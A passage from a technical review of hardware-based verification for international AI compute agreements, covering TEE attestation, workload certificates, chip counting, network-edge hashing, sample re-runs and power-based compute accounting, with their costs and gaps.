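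It is harder to establish that the serving program uses the model as claimed. Shiina and colleagues wrote an automatic checker that looks for ways their agent software could leak data. It examined 41,622 elementary statements, including code from outside libraries, in under eight minutes. But the checker does not cover vLLM, the widely used program that runs the model. The researchers trust vLLM to keep users' requests separate and not to communicate with the outside. Attestation shows which version of vLLM a server loaded, but people still have to read the code to find out what that version does.

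CORDE's test suggests that compulsory logging need not slow an agent much. On a server with one NVIDIA H100, an agent worked through 723 tasks that involved frequent requests to outside services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44 per cent. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the log.

The log covers data that leaves the TEE, not every computation inside it. Shiina and colleagues also assume the provider avoids any misconduct its users could detect, because it wants to keep their trust. But a state that expected a large advantage from cheating might accept being caught later.

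### Certificates for a workload

Baker and colleagues outline how chips could certify what they ran, in addition to reporting what they loaded. These workload certificates require secure boot, which allows a chip to run only approved firmware and an approved operating system. That software would monitor each workload and sign a statement about it.

When loading a workload onto the cluster, the owner first declares in a fixed format whether the workload is training or inference. The owner also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the model weights, the training data and the users' data. The code doesn't need a separate declaration, because the system software has access to the code the owner loads.

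The system software next analyses the code, or the data moving through the cluster, to check whether the declared weights and data are the real ones. This check can't rely on a training run's output being the trained model, since an owner could hide a forbidden model inside an output that looks harmless. Nor can it rely on all the training data coming from outside, because a cluster can generate its own. The software would have to look for patterns that are hard to disguise. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the weights are the main output at the end.

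The check of compliance asks whether the model, data and code meet the agreed rules, for instance whether the model passed a required safety test. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to carry out either check:

- The system software runs it directly on the cluster.
- The inspecting party runs its own tests inside a TEE, which keeps the tests secret from the owner and the model secret from the inspecting party.
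- The system software signs a log, and the inspecting party tests the logged data later, inside a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

A certificate also has to be hard to withhold, or an owner could delete the inconvenient ones. Proving that no workload is missing is a separate problem.

This is still only an outline. Baker and colleagues list making the accuracy check work against an owner that disguises its weights and data as an open research problem. The system software would also have to be very secure. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors expose only tens of thousands of lines to attack, and one security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. An operating system built only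 for verification could also be much smaller than Linux.

The approved software would also have to stay in place between checks. A firmware update could remove the option to turn secure boot off, although people have exploited flaws in vendors' past attempts to do this. A hardware counter could record any time the chip spent running other firmware. The inspecting party could send challenges at random times and demand very fast answers.

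### Chips that check their neighbours

An owner could build a cluster in which only some chips follow the certificate rules. The non-compliant chips could exchange data without logging it, and a non-compliant processor could send unlogged instructions to a compliant accelerator. The compliant chips' certificates would then cover only part of the workload.

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips check the other chips. Each chip would present a certificate, signed by the inspecting party, showing that it was running the required software. Alternatively, the processor in charge of the cluster could record the identity of every chip in the workload certificate, which would expose any chip the owner had added or left out. Encryption or repeated challenges could confirm that each connection still led to the same chip.

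Cross-TEE attestation would become relevant in a mixed cluster. If NVIDIA and Huawei accelerators shared a workload under the control of AMD processors, each chip would have to verify that the other vendors' chips were compliant. If the chips checked each other directly, each type would need code and a root key for every other type. DHTee and similar designs try to solve this problem.

The certificates that Baker and colleagues suggest would avoid much of that work. A chip would need only the inspecting party's public key to check any of its neighbours. The inspecting party would still have to read each vendor's evidence and decide whether to believe it before issuing certificates, so they would simplify communication between the chips without settling whose root to trust. The inspecting party would also gain considerable power, because a chip without a valid certificate could not join the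 cluster.

Accelerators would need new functions for this, which their vendors would probably have to add because much of the firmware is closed. The published tests of mixed-hardware attestation included no accelerators, so they don't show that accelerators from different vendors can check one another.

### Certificates that already work

AICert, an open-source tool from Mithril Security, uses a TPM to certify fine-tuning, which is extra training for an existing model. Mithril Security explains that AICert adds the hashes of the training inputs and the final weights to the TPM's last two registers, and the TPM signs them together with its record of the loaded software. According to Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, anyone who has the training inputs can check that they match the certificate. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes fine-tuning as a stand-in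 for a full training run, which the tool does not yet cover.

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that the certificate proves a particular piece of code ran on some data, and that someone else has to examine the code and the data. Users also have to trust the cloud provider, which in an inspection might be the owner of the chips.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge describe a system they built that certifies test results and then links them to the answers users receive. The process has three steps.

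1. The developer can use a TEE to compress its model, and the TEE certifies that the smaller model came from the original.
2. The developer and the auditor send the model and the tests, both encrypted, to a TEE. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed result with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. When a user sends a question, another TEE checks that it has loaded the tested model. It returns the answer with evidence that links the question, the answer, the model and the test result.

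The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. It was about 100 times slower than an ordinary GPU, producing 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second instead of 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the GPU. Working without a GPU raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

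They also suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This might appeal to two rivals who trust different hardware. However, every TEE that runs the audit needs a copy of the model and the tests, and a flaw in any one TEE could reveal both.

### Proving how a model was trained

*PAL*M* covers the widest range of operations. On a server with an Intel TDX processor and one H100, it can certify dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and individual answers. For training, the signed evidence contains hashes of the data, the settings, the model's design, its tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and the finished weights. An attestation verifier can therefore confirm that a particular model came from particular data without seeing either.

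Training data causes a technical problem because it often does not fit into protected memory. The program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the owner could change a record between one reading and the next. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. The researchers therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the results:

D = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

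Here dᵢ is record i, h turns a record and its index into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't change D. If the owner substitutes, repeats or leaves out a record, D changes. Including the index also stops the owner from supplying record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

Each multiplication takes about 2.4 milliseconds, however much work the model then does with the record. In the training test, each worker process handled about 572,000 records, which added roughly 23 minutes to a run of nearly seven hours. The added time matters most when there is little other work to do.

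| Operation, with data read from disk | Share of total time due to PAL*M |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU knowledge benchmark | 11.2% |
| Preparing a dataset | 37.6% |
| One answer from Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4% |
| A session of 50 questions with Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% |

A larger model does more work on each record, so the share for training should fall as models grow. The number of machines is a bigger obstacle than speed. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and fits on one GPU, while frontier developers train on thousands of GPUs at once. The researchers suggest that each machine could certify its own portion of the data and that a verifier could multiply the partial results together. They leave how to handle faulty or dishonest machines to future work.

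PAL*M therefore comes close to checking that a declaration is accurate, but only for a workload that fits on one server. It provides little evidence of compliance unless someone the inspecting party trusts has established what the hashed data contains.

### How many GPUs one environment can cover

NVIDIA's Hopper chips have a mode called Protected PCIe that puts eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips into one virtual machine. NVIDIA achieved this partly by leaving the links between the GPUs unencrypted. The attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Papers on AI governance still repeat an older limit on the size of an attested environment. Schnabl and colleagues, for instance, wrote in 2025 that protected GPU computing did not support multiple GPUs. That was true of Hopper's standard mode, which NVIDIA's release notes limit to one GPU per protected virtual machine.

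| NVIDIA hardware | GPUs in one protected environment | Encryption between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard mode | 1 | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | No |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 processors | Yes |

The figure for Vera Rubin comes from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, which describes a whole rack as a single security domain. NVIDIA announced in 2026 that the platform was in full production. The limit still depends on the product. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run protected containers, shows support for the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell server card, only as a single GPU.

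These larger environments would simplify an inspection. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 separate environments with one GPU each, 1,250 with eight, or 139 with 72. But a large training run would still spread across many racks, and the inspector would have to establish how those racks exchanged data. A single security domain also keeps outsiders away from the workload without revealing what it is. NVIDIA warns customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

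Protection does at least slow workloads less than it used to. On a B300 system with updated serving software, NVIDIA measured a 1 to 7.5 per cent loss in a large language model's throughput, whereas Yin and Wang found a loss of 13 to 27 per cent before such updates. Owners would therefore find it harder to reject protected mode for being slow.

### What AI companies offer publicly

Current attested AI services mainly protect users' privacy. Microsoft sells one through its Azure cloud, and Shiina and colleagues report similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also records its programs and model weights in a log run by an outside company, currently Cloudflare, so that it cannot replace them without leaving a public trace. This helps outsiders establish which software and model handled a request, but not what Meta runs on its other servers.

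*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, based on evidence from four vendors. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial production. This is a low bar because the rating covers only whether the technology is available, not whether a government could rely on it. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating for five.

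Readiness also depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes the company that develops a model from the deployer, which runs it for users, because a deployer could subvert the attestation or lie about which model it is running. Most of the 15 work well enough if the deployer cooperates and the users have limited skills. None of the 20 is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

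Ansari found a similar mismatch in hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the tools a treaty would need most, including proof of training and counters that record a chip's computations, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough.

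## Undeclared workloads and evidence from outside the chip

Even if every chip could certify its workloads, an inspector would still need to check whether any certificates were missing. Attestation cannot establish this because it proves only that something is present. A report does not cover a second protected machine on the same server, and a chip that nobody challenges produces no report. Ten thousand valid reports therefore show that approved software is on 10,000 servers, but not that it is the only software there or that the owner has no other servers.

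Nobody could prove that an owner does no undeclared work at all. Gloria Z instead defines completeness as an upper limit on the computing power missing from the declarations. How low that limit must be depends on what an owner could do with a small share of its chips.

### What one per cent of a cluster can do

Suppose an owner has N GPUs that each perform r operations per second, and diverts a share s of them to undeclared work. It reaches a total of T operations after

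t = T / (s × N × r)

For Gloria Z's example, with 1 per cent of 10,000 GPUs diverted and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations, this gives

t = 10²⁴ / (0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The same formula gives the times for other shares and thresholds.

| Share diverted | GPUs | Time to 10²³ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
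|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 100 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

*How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposed agreements that set such thresholds. The Institute's threshold of 10²⁴ operations is the lowest. Another proposal uses 10²⁵, and two use 10²⁷, which 100 GPUs would take more than 300 years to reach. But the Institute's proposal also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, which the same 100 GPUs would reach in 12 days.

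Real training would take longer than these figures suggest, because they are based on an H100's theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's peak, which would increase 116 days to about 230. Under the strictest proposal, an inspecting party would still have to account for more than 99 per cent of the cluster's work.

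### Completeness on the chip

Baker and colleagues outline four ways for chips to expose a missing workload certificate. All four require secure boot, so that the software that issues the certificates is always running.

The first is a counter on each chip that records how many certificates the chip has issued, in storage that can only count upwards, for example by burning tiny fuses. The inspecting party sends a nonce, receives a signed count and compares it with the number of certificates the owner has handed over. If the count is 412 and the owner has handed over 411, one is missing. This works only if the owner cannot reset the counter or run the chip without the approved software.

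A chip could instead keep its records in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspecting party gives the chip a password at start-up and later asks for it back. A correct answer shows that the chip has had power throughout, so its records should be intact. However, accidental faults would also erase some records. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, according to figures that Cankaya and colleagues cite. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every five hours. Not every failure cuts the power, but the inspecting party would have to investigate many gaps caused by accidents.

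The third method, compute accounting, compares the work an owner declares with the work its chips could have done. Each certificate records how many GPU-hours the workload used. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs provides 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the certificates add up to 7.128 million, the missing 72,000 GPU-hours equal a month's work by 100 GPUs. Those GPUs may have been idle, so the method works best when the owner says that its chips ran almost continuously. It also requires an independent count of the chips.

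The fourth method uses licences that lapse. Each chip periodically sends its certificates to the inspecting party and restricts its functions if no confirmation comes back in time. An owner who withheld a certificate would lose the use of the chip. Such licences could also disable chips in a secret data centre, which the other methods cannot do. But they would give whoever issues the confirmations power over a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues also warn that protecting the licensing mechanism against tampering poses major technical challenges.

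### Why every method needs a list of chips

A counter is useful only if someone knows the chip exists and reads it. Compute accounting starts from the number of chips, so an incomplete list makes the total too low. Licences restrict only chips with a built-in lock, so inspectors would have to find the older chips that lack it and check that factories put it into every new one.

No complete public list of frontier AI chips exists. *How to Catch a GPU* uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to unspecified owners in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal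 where it is. Epoch AI had looked only for large data centres, and the ones it had identified house about 15 per cent of the total.

Smaller hidden data centres are much harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it if the owner doesn't try to hide it. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s, the number in Gloria Z's example, fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

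*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. Chips already sold are the main problem, and neither attestation nor equipment at known data centres can solve it.

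### Hashing what enters and leaves

The main alternative to on-chip verification is to collect evidence with separate equipment, such as a network tap, which copies or records the data passing through a cable.

Taps between individual chips would reveal the most about a workload, but those links carry around a terabyte per second, use proprietary designs and are often built into the same package as the chip. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to reach. A tap there would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues also note that nobody yet has a reliable method for taking such samples and proving that the cluster ran only the declared program.

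Cankaya and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by placing their device at the edge of the data centre. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users' requests would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, less than a single link between servers can carry. In their June 2026 design, the device hashes this traffic and overwrites the parts of messages where the owner could hide information. It also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the owner cannot easily signal through their timing.

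The owner keeps the original data. Later, the inspecting party picks a hash and asks the owner to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 messages, each message contains one token, and two successive answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The owner finds the two answers in its records and sends them, along with their requests, to a separate verification cluster. That cluster repeats the computation, rebuilds the 150 messages and checks whether they produce the same hash.

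The inspecting party needs to check only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of records are false and 3,200 are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 96 per cent. The total number of records doesn't affect the result, so a larger cluster needs no more checks. If the share of false records were ten times smaller, the same confidence would take about ten times as many checks. The calculation assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

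The 0.1 per cent is a share of records, not of computing power. A training run can occupy many chips for months and send out very little data, so a low rate of false records does not by itself keep undeclared computation low. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge do not directly prevent undeclared work, though the taps make it hard to get the results out. They leave measuring how busy the chips were to other methods.

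Keeping the data would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. They deliberately estimated high by assuming that every token is sent in its own message of about 200 bytes.

The paper does not cover compliance, hidden data centres, the guarding of the building, or exactly how the verification cluster repeats a computation. It also focuses on clusters that answer requests from outside customers. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft that places the device in a larger system, explains that training is harder to monitor because either the monitored area would have to include the whole training cluster, or inspectors would have to tap the much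 faster networks inside it.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The hashes prove only that the owner has not changed its records since the data crossed the network. To check that the declared computation produced the data, someone has to repeat part of the computation. For training, a verification cluster could start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the training up to the next saved copy and compare the results. For inference, it could repeat a random sample of requests.

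According to Baker and colleagues, a re-run has to show that the declared computation produces the declared result, and that there is no practical way to produce a convincing declaration without doing the work. The second is harder to show. Researchers have proposed further checks, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but have tested them only in limited experiments.

The verification cluster also has to satisfy both the owner and the inspecting party. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party supply and guard the cluster's chips while the owner controls what information leaves. Cankaya's draft instead places three small computers with different supply chains inside the owner's data centre. The owner trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The computers release a result only if all three agree.

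Small, trusted computers would be too slow to run a large model, so in the draft's design, ordinary accelerators do the heavy calculations. A simple trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the owner's declared answer. The accelerator cannot copy an answer it has never received, so if its own answer matches the declared one, that is good evidence even if neither side trusts the accelerator.

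A re-run can also give a different result when the owner has done nothing wrong, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. Cankaya argues that an owner can make inference exactly repeatable by recording a few details, including the GPU model, the software versions and how many requests the GPU processed together. One reader of the draft objected that exact repetition would require control over every part of the software and would make monitored chips slow and expensive to use. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

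False alarms also weaken deterrence. If honest owners regularly fail checks because of software faults, a dishonest owner who fails one can blame a fault too. Cankaya's draft calls for testing to find the normal error rate and for an agreed procedure to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify the procedure.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove that a computation gave a particular result without revealing the data or the model's weights. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspecting party could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take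 about ten times as much computation, according to an estimate in the draft. Reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

### Measuring power and chip-hours

Re-running can show that declared work is genuine, but only a measurement of total activity can show whether anything else took place. Compute accounting can get this total from electricity meters and other sensors instead of from the chips. In principle, the number of operations between times a and b is

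operations = ∫ₐᵇ P(t) × e(t) dt

where P is the power the chips draw, in watts, and e is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. Power is easy to measure, but e depends on the type of calculation, the temperature, the chip's clock speed and even its wear.

The inspecting party could avoid estimating e by counting chip-hours and asking how many the declared work should have needed:

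chip-hours needed = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves, ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. If the inspecting party assumes 50 per cent and the owner's engineers achieve 55, the declared work takes about 9 per cent fewer chip-hours than expected. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the time of about 900 would be unaccounted for, nine times the number in Gloria Z's example. Weather also matters at this level of precision, as Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

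A third approach compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared workload should produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes identifying workloads from power use as difficult when the owner is a state, but more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code. More sensors would also help. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers.

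The same report suggests physically limiting the connections between chips. Chips could have fast connections within groups of 128, while connections outside each group could carry text but would be too slow for large training runs across many groups. This would strongly restrict frontier training, but it would not prevent the violation in Gloria Z's example, which needs only 100 GPUs.

### On-chip and off-chip evidence compared

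| | On-chip evidence | Off-chip evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Potentially direct access to code, data and model weights | Activity inferred from network traffic, power use and repeated samples |
| Use with existing chips | Limited to chips with adequate security features; others may need replacing | Possible with many existing chips, although the most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
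| Confidentiality | Chips or TEEs can check secret data and release only a result | Hashes can leave the site, but the original data has to enter a verification cluster |
| Trust required | The chip's designer, manufacturer, keys and firmware | The sensors, the verification cluster and the physical security of the site |

If the chips were secure, on-chip evidence would be better than off-chip evidence for detecting small violations, because it could record operations directly. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip methods to leave significant margins of error and recommend them mainly where a small amount of undeclared work would be tolerable. They add that such work may be more tolerable in the early years of an agreement than later, since developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

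Off-chip equipment is clearly easier to trust than the chip itself. Engineers can design a tap or a meter purely for security, both sides can examine it, and they can replace it without discarding the accelerator. A chip that both runs and verifies a workload faces commercial pressure to be fast. But achieving small margins of error might require a sensor for every accelerator, and therefore millions of sensors. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months.

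Neither approach is clearly better for confidentiality. A flaw in a TEE could expose the data it protects. With off-chip checks, the owner must keep customers' requests and answers for as long as the agreement requires, which creates a large store of sensitive data. Someone could also guess a very short message from its hash, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover more text.

### Combining them, and the problem of encryption

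The two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so together they are stronger than either alone. An attestation report might be forged or an electricity meter badly calibrated, but neither fault would affect the other kind of evidence. They can also fill each other's gaps, since certificates could give the verification cluster exact values to reproduce, while power measurements could suggest that a cluster did more work than its certificates cover. An agreement could start by monitoring existing chips with off-chip equipment, then rely more on evidence from the chips themselves as owners replace them with secure ones.

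People might also reveal an undeclared data centre that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice that a declaration was false. But a determined state could share the secret with only a few loyal people, and automation may reduce the number of staff it needs.

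Encryption makes taps and TEEs harder to combine, because a tap on an encrypted link records only unreadable data. In protected mode, NVIDIA's newer GPUs encrypt even the links between them. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could disclose the keys only to chips under their own supervision, if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, owners could leave protected mode off during normal work and turn it on only for occasional tests on a small part of the cluster, but the cluster would then lose much of the protection that makes TEEs attractive.

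Encryption is easier to handle at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues place their device behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the device hashes the ciphertext, and the owner stores the keys so that the verification cluster can decrypt the data later.

That solution works only if the owner has the keys. In private AI services such as WhatsApp's, the user's device encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it, and the company that owns the servers never sees the key. The software inside the TEE would have to save the keys or the original data for inspectors, which would weaken the privacy promised to users. Inspectors would also need attestation to confirm that this software was running, so the tap's evidence would again depend on the chip.
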